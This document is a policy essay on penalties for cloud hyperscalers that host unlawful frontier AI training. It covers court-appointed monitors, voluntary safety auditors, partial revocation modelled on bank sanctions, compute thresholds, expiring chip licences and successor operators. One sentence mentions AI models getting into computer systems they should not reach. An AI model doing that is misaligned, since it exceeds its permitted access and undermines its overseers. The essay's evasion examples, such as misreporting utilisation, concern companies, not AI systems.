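Finding a monitor may be harder than deciding what to show them. Few people understand how a cluster of 100,000 chips works, and most of them work for hyperscalers, chipmakers or AI developers. Under Galeotti's rules, a candidate must not have worked for the company in the past two years, and the company must promise not to hire the monitor for at least two years afterwards. Engineers who move between a handful of employers would give up a large part of their future job market in return for capped hourly rates.

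Candidates must also certify that they hold "no interest in" the company and have "no relationship with" it or its affiliates. A strict reading would exclude anyone with a pension invested in Microsoft shares and any consulting firm that keeps its files on Azure. A regulator would have to write a looser rule for hyperscalers or build its own staff of experts.

Monitors are also slow to appoint. Selection alone takes about 12 weeks, and a developer can finish a large training run in less time. A monitor can therefore do little about the violation that led to the settlement, and is useful instead for detecting later violations.

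In the invented example, the unlawful run is worth $10 billion to the hyperscaler. If the worst it expects is a $3 billion fine, even a monitor who catches every violation will not deter it. If it is sure that detection would lead to a partial revocation costing it $60 billion, the chance of detection has to exceed about 17% to deter the run, so a monitor who raised that chance from 10% to 20% would be enough. A monitor is therefore a poor substitute for revocation but could be a very good addition to a partial one.

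### The auditors that six AI companies agreed to hire

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outsiders check their AI safety work without a legal settlement requiring it. On 29 September 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, an independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that reviews the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

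On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration to form an internal safety team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

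Such an auditor has much less power than a monitor. The company hires the auditor without needing a prosecutor's approval, and no prosecutor can make the company follow the recommendations. The accord includes no penalties (Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*). If an auditor reported that a company's controls did not work, the company would face embarrassment and perhaps questions from the administration. The text allows that Congress might later turn these steps into law, and an auditor with a legal duty to report to a regulator would be much closer to a monitor.

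Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers, have not signed the accord, although Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it. Both companies had joined the voluntary safety commitments that the Biden administration arranged in 2023, some of which provided for outside oversight but did not specify who would carry it out (Fortune, 2023). Google is therefore the only one of the three largest hyperscalers due to have an auditor. The promised controls cover how the signatories' own models behave, such as whether a model gets into computer systems it should not reach. The published commitments do not require the auditor to examine what Google's cloud customers are training.

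The audits could still ease the shortage of experts, because several firms will have to learn how a frontier developer works internally. But under the Criminal Division's rule on recent relationships, whoever audits Google in 2027 probably could not serve as its monitor before 2029.

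## Revoking permission only for frontier-scale AI services

A partial revocation would stop a hyperscaler from supplying frontier-scale service, meaning enough connected AI chips to train or run the most capable models, but let its ordinary cloud business continue. Nobody has tried this with a cloud provider. Bank regulators have placed similar restrictions on BNP Paribas and Wells Fargo, and both banks kept their licences.

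### BNP Paribas loses part of its dollar business

In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas admitted moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for clients under US sanctions, mostly in Sudan. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* describes how staff removed clients' names from payment messages and continued after the bank's own lawyers told them this was illegal. BNP pleaded guilty to conspiracy and agreed to part with 13 employees, including its chief operating officer, and to keep an existing monitor for two more years.

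Benjamin Lawsky's department in New York, which had threatened Standard Chartered two years earlier, proposed a suspension of dollar clearing as one condition for not revoking BNP's state licence, according to International Business Times UK's *BNP Paribas Faces One Year Ban on US Dollar Clearing*. The threat of revocation probably helped Lawsky get the smaller penalty.

The suspension lasted all of 2015 and covered the business lines where most of the misconduct had happened. Firstpost's *BNP Paribas agrees to pay $9 bn after pleading guilty* lists them as oil and gas finance run from Geneva, Paris and Singapore, trade finance in Milan, and oil and gas clients in Rome. BNP also lost the right to clear dollars for unaffiliated banks in New York and London for two years, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *BNP Paribas pays $8.9bn, senior staff exit over US sanctions breaches*.

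Clients had six months to make other arrangements, which Fortune's *BNP Paribas to pay $8.8 billion to settle sanctions violations charges* (2014) calls an important concession to the bank. BNP Paribas (2014) planned to send the affected payments through another bank and expected no material impact on those clients. Bank of America Merrill Lynch agreed to clear dollars for BNP's Swiss commodity unit, according to Energy Risk's *BAML to clear US dollars for BNP commodity finance unit*. An oil trader could therefore stay with BNP while a rival handled its dollar payments.

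This arrangement protected customers well, but it may have weakened the penalty. BNP's shares rose 3.6% on the morning after the settlement, as Fortune's *BNP shares rise as bank escapes worst case outcome* (2014) reported, because investors had feared a complete ban. Investors were also reacting to the end of months of uncertainty, so the rise does not show that the suspension did BNP no harm, but they clearly did not regard it as a disaster.

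### Wells Fargo's seven years without growth

Wells Fargo's penalty lasted much longer. In 2016 the public learned that the bank had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and more scandals followed. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. The bank would also replace four directors that year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). It could still take deposits and make any kind of loan, as long as its total assets stayed under the cap.

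Wells Fargo expected the cap to reduce its profit by $300 million to $400 million in the first year, according to *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018). In January 2023, Refinitiv (2023) put the forgone profit at $6.5 billion, which meant about $70 billion of lost market value at the bank's usual valuation. By February 2025, the forgone profit had reached roughly $36 billion, according to Levitt's Bloomberg article *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*.

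The $36 billion estimate assumes that Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown as fast as its main rivals. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, an analysis by Risk.net, found that other large American banks increased their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8% while the cap was in force. But Wells Fargo's reputation might have lost it customers even without the cap, so the cap may not account for the full $36 billion.

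There is fairly good evidence that Wells Fargo reformed. By late 2024 it was spending $2.5 billion a year more on risk and control than in 2018 and had added 10,000 staff in that area, according to The Daily Upside's *Wells Fargo's Costly Asset Cap Likely to Be Lifted in 2025*. Levitt says the bank checked thousands of processes for gaps. One manager had opened a closet in a branch and found a mound of unopened deposit bags. Executives had to defend each repair before a panel that scored it out of 100, and had to redo some of the work if the score was low.

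The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted Wells Fargo's growth cap on 3 June 2025, after outside reviewers and its own staff had assessed the bank's changes. It ended the rest of the order in March 2026 and noted that the work had "spanned nearly a decade" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) says that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited the bank's managers and board as well as strict supervision. Wells Fargo also changed its chief executive during the cap, so nobody can say how much of the reform the cap itself produced.

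Executives had expected to finish in about a year. In 2016, regulators had imposed a narrower penalty that worked much faster. They barred Wells Fargo from certain acquisitions and from setting up new international units until it fixed its plan for being wound down in a crisis, and the bank submitted an acceptable plan within months. A hyperscaler could probably fix its customer records about as quickly, but a regulator that demanded a change in the whole company's culture might wait years.

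The cap also hurt some customers. When the pandemic began in 2020, Wells Fargo calculated that it could make only $10 billion in emergency loans to small businesses before reaching the cap. The Federal Reserve (2020) agreed not to count these loans towards the cap, but required the bank to pass the benefits to the Treasury or to non-profits that helped small businesses. The programme's first $349 billion ran out days later, and by then Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million of loans. A compute regulator could copy the exemption, letting a hyperscaler provide an urgently needed service without profiting from it.

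Other banks noticed how long the cap lasted. In October 2024 an analyst asked Citigroup's chief executive whether her bank was under a secret asset cap, and she gave a vague answer. Citigroup's shares had fallen 5% by the time she denied it. Investors, at least, feared a partial penalty because a regulator had imposed one and kept it in place.

### The OCC writes down a ladder, then removes part of it

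The OCC, the US bank regulator that later capped TD Bank's growth, set out when it would use such restrictions in 2023. Its acting head was Michael Hsu. Hsu (2023), in *Detecting, Preventing, and Addressing Too Big To Manage*, described four steps for large banks:

1. a private notice of the weakness
2. a public order, sometimes with a fine
3. limits on growth, business activities or payments to shareholders
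4. forced sale of parts of the bank

Hsu argued that a bank's repeated failure to fix its problems was evidence that it had become too big to manage. He considered a forced sale practical because the largest American banks already had to be "separable", which meant identifying in advance business lines they could sell quickly. No comparable rule makes hyperscalers prepare to separate their AI business. Such a rule would make a partial revocation much easier.

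In May 2023, the OCC added the approach to its enforcement manual, *PPM 5310-3*. An appendix created a presumption in favour of increasingly severe action against banks with persistent weaknesses, such as three years of poor ratings or several enforcement actions in three years. Such a bank might eventually have to shrink, sell subsidiaries or leave some markets.

The OCC deleted that appendix on 27 August 2026 (OCC, 2026). Under its new manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (OCC, 2026), enforcement can still escalate, but staff are to use the least intervention reasonably necessary. The OCC can still take any lawful action at any time, including restricting a bank, but it is no longer presumed to do so, and that presumption made the 2023 version useful as a threat.

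The new policy also puts material financial risks ahead of other failings. That would be the wrong test for AI permits, because a hyperscaler that hosts an unlawful training run may be financially sound.

### Five restrictions on a hyperscaler

A compute regulator could use a similar series of restrictions, each added to those before it. In British law, section 312R(3) already lets financial regulators treat a cloud provider's services and customers differently, but a new scheme would have to define the restrictions for AI chips.

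| Restriction | Who loses most, besides the provider | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No new frontier customers | Developers looking for a supplier | Compare large accounts with a list made on the day of the order |
| No new AI chips | Anyone waiting for AI capacity, including small firms | Chipmakers' delivery records, serial numbers, electricity use |
| No new large clusters | Developers planning bigger models | Inspections of network equipment and links between sites |
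| No training above a threshold | Developers in the middle of a run | Scheduling records, added up across related accounts |
| No frontier-scale service | Everyone who uses large models hosted there | Electricity use and idle chips |

A ban on new frontier customers may cost the provider very little. AI chips were scarce in late 2026, so a hyperscaler that had to turn away a new frontier developer could rent the same chips to smaller customers or to developers it already served, possibly including the one whose training run led to the penalty. To be effective, the order would have to exclude that developer by name and stop existing customers from renting chips on behalf of new ones.

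A ban on new chips is closer to the Wells Fargo cap but would hurt a provider much sooner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade. If that growth continued, a hyperscaler whose largest cluster can host a leading training run today could host one only a quarter of the leading size a year later.

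The regulator would have to cap total computing power rather than the number of chips, since the hyperscaler could otherwise replace each old chip with a faster one. The cap would also have to include computing power that the hyperscaler rents. Microsoft, for example, rents AI capacity from smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and could get around a ban on buying chips by renting more.

An operator can build a larger cluster without buying chips by linking machines it already has. A ban on new clusters would prohibit this. A regulator could also impose that ban without the chip ban, so that small firms waiting for a few dozen chips could still get them. Inspectors would look for new high-speed switches and cables, and for heavy traffic between sites that previously worked separately.

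A ban on large training runs affects work already in progress. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so a developer whose run was stopped could resume it on another cluster if it could find one. It might have to rewrite software first, particularly if it had been using Google's or Amazon's own chips instead of Nvidia's. The regulator could let a lawful run finish and forbid the next one, which would harm innocent developers less but delay the penalty by a few months.

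The last restriction is the easiest to check. Idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones, so inspectors could measure electricity use without working out what any customer's program was doing. But this restriction would also stop the provider from running finished models for the public, and far more people depend on those than on a training run.

### From a threshold to chips and days

A threshold counts the total operations in a training run:

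operations = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. With 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and 40% utilisation, a cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It reaches 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same formula gives the times for other clusters:

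| Chips | Days to reach 10^25 operations | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 289 |
| 32,000 | 9 | 90 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 29 |

A limit on cluster size therefore slows a training run without preventing it. To keep a developer below 10^26 operations during a one-year order, the regulator would have to limit it to about 7,900 chips at this speed and utilisation.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions two figures that regulatory proposals often use, 10^20 operations a second for a cluster and 10^25 operations for a training run. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, has a peak speed of exactly 10^20. At 40% utilisation it would pass 10^25 operations in three days, so a regulator that enforced only the speed limit would do almost nothing to enforce the training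 limit.

Utilisation is also easy to misreport. Suppose a run performs 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, but the operator records 30%. The recorded total is then 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. A cautious regulator could assume 100% utilisation unless the operator proved otherwise. The calculated total for the cluster of 100,000 chips would then reach 10^26 in under 12 days, and the regulator would need to examine many lawful runs more closely.

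The rule must also say what counts as an operation. Many AI chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the chip speed in the formula depends on which number format the developer uses to train the model.

### Why fixed thresholds age

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose the amount needed halves every eight months, roughly the rate Anson Ho and colleagues estimated for language models in 2024. After two years, a developer could use 10^26 operations to train a model that would have needed 8 × 10^26 at the start. By then, a restriction that had kept the provider out of frontier training would allow some of that training again.

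Faster and cheaper chips also bring more developers over the threshold. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations because very few, if any, had used that much. As training runs of that size become common, a ban at the same level affects more customers, including some far behind the frontier. Over time, a fixed threshold can therefore fail to stop dangerous models while restricting ordinary developers.

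Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold using a broad set of capability tests, lowering it when a new model matches the performance of older ones with less computing power. They point out that the European Commission can already update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. They also want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

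A hyperscaler under a three-year restriction could reasonably complain if the regulator revised the threshold to make the penalty stricter halfway through without any new violation. The order could avoid this by setting a schedule at the start, for example by lowering the threshold by a set percentage every six months.

### Can a regulator separate the frontier part?

High-end AI chips are fairly easy to separate from the rest of the cloud. The largest AI clusters usually occupy their own buildings or halls, with dense wiring and special cooling that a hospital's records system does not need. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Rules aimed at these chips can therefore leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

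But an AI cluster may share its power connection, long-distance cables, storage, sign-in system and some of its engineers with the ordinary cloud. In Amazon's October 2025 outage, a fault in one shared database spread to services that seemed unrelated. An order to close a whole site could do similar damage, while an order to stop renting out linked AI chips above a certain number would leave the shared systems running.

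Separating training from serving (running the finished model to answer users' requests) is harder, because the same chips can do both. An operator can serve users by day and train on the same chips at night, so an inspector cannot tell by counting chips which work they will do next.

The connections between chips offer a way to distinguish training a model from running one. A traditional training run links tens of thousands of chips, whereas a copy of a finished model usually runs on a much smaller group. O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypted connections that could limit how many chips can work together. If the limit were a few hundred, a hyperscaler could still use many separate groups to serve existing models to millions of people, but it would find training a new model much harder.

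That distinction is becoming less reliable. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer trains it on its successes. Most of the computing can go into the attempts, which look like ordinary serving and do not need a giant cluster. Developers are also getting better at training across sites with slower connections. A limit on connections would still make frontier training slower and more expensive, but the regulator would also need access to job records.

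Banning a hyperscaler only from selling frontier-scale service to others might not hurt it if it also trains its own models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2026 that the largest American hyperscalers owned more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owned about a quarter. Google uses much of its share for its own products and models. If a regulator imposed this ban on Google, the company could use the freed chips to train its own model, Gemini. The ban would then hurt Google's customers, some of whom compete with it, and might even help Google.

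The restriction therefore has to cover the provider's own training. This makes it much more damaging to Google than to a company that only rents out chips, because Google could fall behind in a market it regards as essential. It also makes the threat harder to carry out, because the government would be holding back one of its country's leading AI developers as well as a cloud company.

### Chip licences that expire

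A regulator could build part of the restriction into the chips. Under a scheme that O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, a chip would perform certain operations only if it had a valid licence. It might work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret identity and a way to recognise the regulator's digital signature.
2. The regulator signs a licence for that chip, valid for a period such as 30 days or for a set number of operations.
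3. The chip checks the signature, then uses a protected clock or meter to track how much of the licence remains.
4. A counter that nobody can turn back stops the operator from using an old licence again.
5. When the licence runs out, the chip stops the restricted work until it receives a new one.

The operator can load the licence by hand, so the chip doesn't need a permanent connection to the regulator.

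*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more flexible version, in which each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can monitor all the data going in and out. This processor could require a current licence only for work above a computing threshold, so a hospital could use the same type of chip to analyse scans without a licence. It could also block the chip if the operator failed to install a software update every three months. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

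Permission that expires unless renewed would appeal to a regulator mainly because it could penalize a hyperscaler without ordering a shutdown. The regulator could also withdraw capacity in stages, renewing permission for 80% of a hyperscaler's chips one month and 60% the next, to give developers time to leave. But officials would still have to refuse the renewal, and the hyperscaler and its customers would lobby them as hard as they would against a shutdown order.

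American law could also undermine an expiring licence, because section 558(c) keeps a permit valid while the agency considers a renewal application filed on time. The chips might then stop while the hyperscaler still had a legal right to operate them. Congress would need to exempt chip licences from this rule or require the regulator to keep issuing short licences while it decided.

The technology is not ready for this job. O'Gara and colleagues list tamper resistance, privacy, cost and the time needed for large-scale deployment as open problems. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who strongly favour such controls, acknowledge that not all mechanisms requiring new hardware are ready to deploy.

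Nvidia's recent AI chips already have some of the features this would need, such as encrypted processing and a way for a chip to prove its identity. But Nvidia opposes remote shutdown. In August 2025, after Chinese officials questioned it about possible back doors, the company publicly argued that its chips should not have "kill switches".

A domestic permit could probably rely on weaker security than an international treaty. Petrie and colleagues want their devices to resist governments that control the building and have years to attack the hardware. To cheat, a hyperscaler under a national permit would have to tamper with tens of thousands of chips despite visits from inspectors, and its employees would have to keep quiet. Seals, random inspections and a modest lock might be enough to make that too risky.

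Licences would not restrict most chips already in data centres, which lack the necessary hardware. If the total computing power of installed chips doubled every year, these older chips would provide at most a quarter of it two years after the rule took effect. But a hyperscaler could keep its older, unlicensed chips for the work it most wanted to hide, so the regulator would still need a register of them.

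The licensing system could also fail. If the regulator's computers broke down for longer than the licences lasted, lawful customers everywhere could lose service at once, as in the CrowdStrike failure. A thief who stole the signing key could issue licences to anyone. Longer licences would reduce the danger from a breakdown but delay the penalty. With 90-day licences, a hyperscaler that had just renewed could finish three 29-day training runs in a row before its chips stopped.

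### Customers who move

A frontier developer that loses its supplier may rent from another hyperscaler. This can be a good outcome if the first operator ignored the rules and the second checks its customers properly. The developer then continues under better supervision, as BNP's oil traders did when another bank cleared their dollars. The first operator loses the business, which is the purpose of the penalty.

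The outcome is worse if the developer moves to a country with weaker rules. The US government could forbid an American hyperscaler to host the work at its foreign sites too, but it would have less control over a foreign operator. Export controls on chips would help only if the operator still needed American hardware. An order that restricted the hyperscaler but left the developer's AI licence untouched might therefore move a dangerous training run without stopping it.

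The scarcity of AI computing power limits how quickly customers can move. Rivals could not easily replace Google's quarter of the world's supply, even though much of it serves Google itself. Developers might have to wait many months for new data centres, and those with the most money would get the available chips first. A university laboratory or a young company could be outbid by a richer developer that had done more to cause the problem. The regulator could reduce this harm by exempting small projects, which do not need frontier-scale service.

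### How long a suspension has to last

A one-year suspension like BNP's might be too short to deter a large company. Suppose the hypothetical hyperscaler loses $15 billion a year without its frontier-scale service, so the $60 billion loss from partial revocation in the earlier example equals four years of suspension. The unlawful training run is still worth $10 billion. If the regulator has a 50% chance of catching the run and is certain to impose the suspension, the loss has to exceed $20 billion, so the suspension must last more than 16 months. If the chance of detection is 10%, the suspension must last almost seven years, about as long as the Wells Fargo cap.

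These figures leave out some of the damage. A developer that moves may sign a multi-year contract with its new supplier, so the hyperscaler could keep losing money after the suspension ends. But it could also recover some of the loss by dividing its clusters among smaller customers. In a market short of AI chips, it might recover a large part of the $15 billion. A regulator would have to estimate both effects to judge whether a suspension was long enough.

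The milder restrictions alone are unlikely to deter a violation worth $10 billion to a hyperscaler. They make more sense for late reports or incomplete customer records, where the hyperscaler gains much less.

### When frontier services become essential

The case for partial revocation depends on frontier-scale services being less essential than the rest of the cloud. Training is still less essential. If a leading model arrives a year late, its developer and investors may lose a great deal, but hospitals can keep using the systems they already have.

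Revoking permission to serve AI models is becoming more disruptive. Hospitals use the models to write up patients' notes, and software companies use them to write and repair code. Once an organisation has built its work around a particular model, turning that model off can cause the kind of disruption that made the threat of full revocation hard to believe. Even the Pentagon had up to six months to stop using Claude.

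Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so if one of them could no longer provide it, customers could switch to another that had enough chips. Google's Gemini depends much more heavily on Google's own data centres. A ban on all frontier-scale service would therefore harm some hyperscalers' users more than others', even if the companies had broken the same rule.

A regulator can avoid much of this harm by banning new training but letting the provider keep serving existing models, except any model produced by the unlawful run. Leaving that model online would let the provider profit from the violation and might expose the public to the danger the licensing scheme was supposed to prevent. The regulator would have a strong reason to withdraw it quickly, before many customers depend on it.

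## Keeping services running after a permit is withdrawn

Partial revocation leaves the company in charge of the rest of its cloud. A regulator that wants to remove the company entirely has to find someone else to run the machines. California has prepared to do this with a power company, and the Australian state of Victoria with a casino. Britain did it with a small cloud provider that had run out of money.

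### California's six steps for PG&E

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to about 16 million people in northern and central California. In 2016 a jury convicted it of crimes connected with a gas pipeline explosion that had killed eight people. Its equipment started fires that killed 22 people in 2017, and the Camp Fire killed 85 more in 2018, according to *Resolution SED-8* (2024) from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the company. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and in June 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire.

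California could hardly punish PG&E by turning off the electricity. In May 2020 CPUC let the company leave bankruptcy on condition that it accept a new enforcement process, which CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process* sets out in six steps:

| Step | Example of a trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enhanced reporting | Too little progress on wildfire safety | PG&E submits a corrective plan within 20 days |
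| 2. Oversight of management | A fire destroys at least 1,000 homes or commercial buildings, apparently because PG&E broke the rules or managed its network badly | More inspections and quarterly appearances before CPUC |
| 3. Monitor | PG&E fails to carry out its step 2 plan | An outsider oversees operations and certifies a new plan |
| 4. Chief restructuring officer | Repeated violations or gross negligence that threaten public safety | An outside executive takes charge of the repairs, with an officer's full authority |
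| 5. Receiver | PG&E fails to carry out its step 4 plan | A court appoints someone to run the company, but not to sell it |
| 6. Licence review | After at least nine months, the receiver concludes that safe service will not return | CPUC can add conditions to the licence or revoke it |

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) would normally go through the enforcement steps in order, although the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) can start at a later step if a more serious trigger occurs. PG&E's managers would lose control of the company long before it lost its licence, and customers would continue to receive electricity throughout.

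California Legislature's *The Golden State Energy Act* (2020) covers what happens after step 6. It lets the governor set up a nonprofit company, Golden State Energy, to replace PG&E. The company can begin a compulsory purchase only if CPUC decides that PG&E's licence should be revoked. It would pay the probable price into court and take possession at once, so PG&E could not delay the transfer by disputing the final price. Under the Act, the company is also expected to take on PG&E's union agreements and pension obligations, which would give the workers a reason to stay.

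CPUC has used only the first step, and its *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E* records no move to a higher one. It placed PG&E in step 1 in April 2021 because the company had done less than 5% of its extra tree clearing in 2020 on its 20 most dangerous power lines. In 2021 PG&E did 98% of this work on the riskiest fifth of its line segments, according to CPUC's *Resolution M-4864* (2022), which released the company from step 1 in December 2022.

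In July 2021, while PG&E was still on step 1, a tree hit one of its lines and started the Dixie Fire, which burned more than 960,000 acres. Insurance Journal reported that September that regulators were considering step 2. Based on the figures in CPUC's resolution, the fire destroyed 931 homes and commercial buildings, 69 short of the trigger's threshold of 1,000. It also destroyed several hundred detached structures, which the trigger does not cover. PG&E also denied breaking any rules. CPUC settled the case for $45 million, of which $40 million went towards replacing the company's paper inspection records with electronic ones.

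The process therefore corrected one specific failure in about 20 months, but nobody has tested the steps that would remove PG&E's managers or owners. The Dixie Fire also suggests a problem with exact triggers. If a compute law required escalation only after an unlawful training run of at least 10^26 operations, a hyperscaler that had hosted an unlawful run of 9 × 10^25 could argue, as PG&E could, that the event fell short of the trigger.

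### Crown Melbourne has to win back its licence

Crown Melbourne holds the only casino licence in Melbourne. In October 2021 a public inquiry under Ray Finkelstein, a former judge, found the company unfit to hold it. The inquiry's findings included money laundering, links to criminals, unpaid tax and the exploitation of gamblers.

Crown argued that revocation would put 12,000 jobs at risk. Finkelstein rejected this because a new operator would probably take over, according to Focus Gaming News. But the Victorian Government's *Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence* explains that he still advised against immediate cancellation because he thought it would put innocent third parties and the state's economy at significant risk. He recommended giving Crown two years to reform.

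The government appointed a barrister, Stephen O'Bryan, as special manager of Crown Melbourne from January 2022. He could veto the board's decisions and see any company document, according to Vixio's *'Disgraceful' Crown Melbourne Leashed After Stay Of Execution*. Crown's own staff kept running the casino. O'Bryan wrote four reports on Crown's reforms, totalling nearly 4,000 pages.

The government went further than Finkelstein and made cancellation the default, as Pilbara News' *Vic royal commission advises against cancelling Crown Melbourne licence* reported. Crown would lose the licence unless a new regulator, the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC), decided by 14 April 2024 that it was "clearly satisfied" Crown was fit again.

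A company can normally keep trading until the regulator revokes its licence. But Crown needed a decision in its favour by a fixed date to keep its licence, so any delay put the licence at risk. A hyperscaler in that position would have good reason to hand over its records quickly.

The reversed default also made it harder for a nervous regulator to back down quietly. A separate inquiry had already found a violation, so the commissioners could not avoid finding one. The legal test of Crown's fitness covered its honesty, finances, ownership and reforms, but not jobs. To save Crown in order to protect jobs, the commissioners would have had to sign a statement about its character that they did not believe.

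They might still have read the evidence generously if they dreaded closing the casino, since changing the default does nothing to reduce the harm from closure. The VGCCC worked on that separately, in what it called "Plan B". VGCCC's *Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2024) describes how the commission realised in early 2022 that Crown had never had to prepare for losing its licence, although other major gambling companies had. It spent the next two years on four preparations:

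- Parliament strengthened the powers of a statutory manager, who would run the casino after a cancellation.
- A commercial adviser worked out how to separate the casino from the rest of Crown.
- The same adviser stood ready to become the statutory manager.
- Crown and its new owner, the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to keep supplying the services that the casino got from its parent company.

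The Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC) wrote that it never wanted to face an operator that was "too big to fail". On 13 March 2024 it decided that it was clearly satisfied Crown Melbourne was suitable to hold its casino licence, and it announced the decision two weeks later in *Crown Melbourne Suitability Decision* (2024). By the time of the decision, Crown had a new owner and an entirely new board, and had been fined A$250 million. It kept its licence, but has to carry out a three-year reform plan and faces another review in 2027.

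Nobody can know whether the VGCCC would have let the licence lapse. O'Bryan had reported that Crown had fixed the failings, so the commission never had to choose between keeping an unfit operator and forcing a disruptive closure. Plan B is the best evidence that the threat was real, because a regulator that intended to back down would have had little reason to spend two years preparing it.

A compute law could copy the reversed default, so that a hyperscaler's permit would end unless the company proved that it had reformed. The regulator could give it two years to do so and tell customers the deadline on the first day, which would let many of them leave before the regulator had to decide. American legislators would have to depart from the usual rule that a permit stays in force while a renewal application is pending, as they would for chip licences that expire.

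### UKCloud is wound down

UKCloud sold cloud services to British public bodies. It needed £30 million to keep trading, and on 25 October 2022 a court ordered it and its parent company into liquidation. The court appointed an official receiver, a civil servant who handles insolvencies. According to Data Center Dynamics' *UKCloud enters liquidation*, he kept the service running with help from special managers while they considered moving the customers or selling the business.

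The government gave the receiver an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, but refused to bail out the company. It warned that customers might face new prices (Parallel Parliament, *Notification of Contingent Liabilities*, 2022). Trendall's *Cabinet Office warned of ‘serious risk’ to services* (2022) reported that customers had to pay seven times the contracted price or move their data quickly.

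UKCloud's customers in effect paid for the rescue, and all of them had left by some point in 2023, less than a year after the liquidation began. According to Data Center Dynamics' *No unexpected disruptions to public services from UKCloud collapse*, a minister said there had been no unexpected disruption to public services and that the indemnity would probably cost taxpayers nothing.

UKCloud is encouraging evidence that a state can keep a cloud running without its owners, but most of its customers had time to leave first. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told The Stack that the "vast majority" of government customers had moved before the liquidation, and Computer Weekly had reported a year earlier that officials were advising departments to leave. The number who remained is not public. UKCloud was also much smaller than a hyperscale provider. It claimed in 2017 to have supported more than 200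 public-sector projects, according to Silicon UK, and Trendall describes it as a £40 million firm, while Amazon's cloud takes in that much in less than three hours.

### Five tools for a hyperscaler

A government could prepare for a hyperscaler's removal in five ways. Each has different weak points:

| Tool | Scale | Proprietary software | Staff | Foreign ownership | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
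| Customers' exit plans | Rivals may lack room | Customers have to rewrite programs | Customers compete for the same engineers | Work whoever owns the provider | Data is at risk while it moves |
| Provider's wind-down plan | Nobody can rehearse all of it | Can show which services share code | Can identify essential people | Parent may leave things out | Spies would want to read it |
| Separate local company | Gives the state a smaller business to rescue | Parent usually owns the code | Local staff can stay | Local courts can reach it | Parent may keep master keys |
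| Money set aside | Would take billions | Can buy licences | Can pay people to stay | Has to be held in the host country | Can pay for new defences |
| Successor operator | Few candidates | Needs code and updates | Needs the old engineers | Home government may forbid help | Has to replace keys and administrators |

DORA already requires EU financial firms to have exit plans for important services, which means finding alternatives and documenting and testing how they would move (Hannes Snellman, *Managing of ICT third-party risk*). The contract must also include a transition period in which the old provider keeps serving the customer. A revocation order would have to allow for this period, or the provider could not lawfully fulfil its contracts.

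Exit plans that would each work alone can fail when many customers leave at once. Suppose 100 banks each need 1,000 servers and all plan to move to the same rival provider, which has 20,000 to spare. Any one bank could move, but if they all left together, only 20 could. Supervisors could find this problem by adding up the capacity that the plans require from each provider. DORA's requirement for exit plans doesn't cover hospitals, so a compute regulator would need a similar rule for them.

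A wind-down plan makes the provider responsible for keeping services running. The largest American banks must explain to regulators how they could fail without causing a crisis, and the authorities can set up a temporary "bridge bank" to take over a failed one. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on a Friday in March 2023, its customers regained access to their deposits the following Monday through a bridge bank with a new chief executive. British rules already require critical third parties to plan how they would end or transfer their most important services to financial firms in an orderly way.

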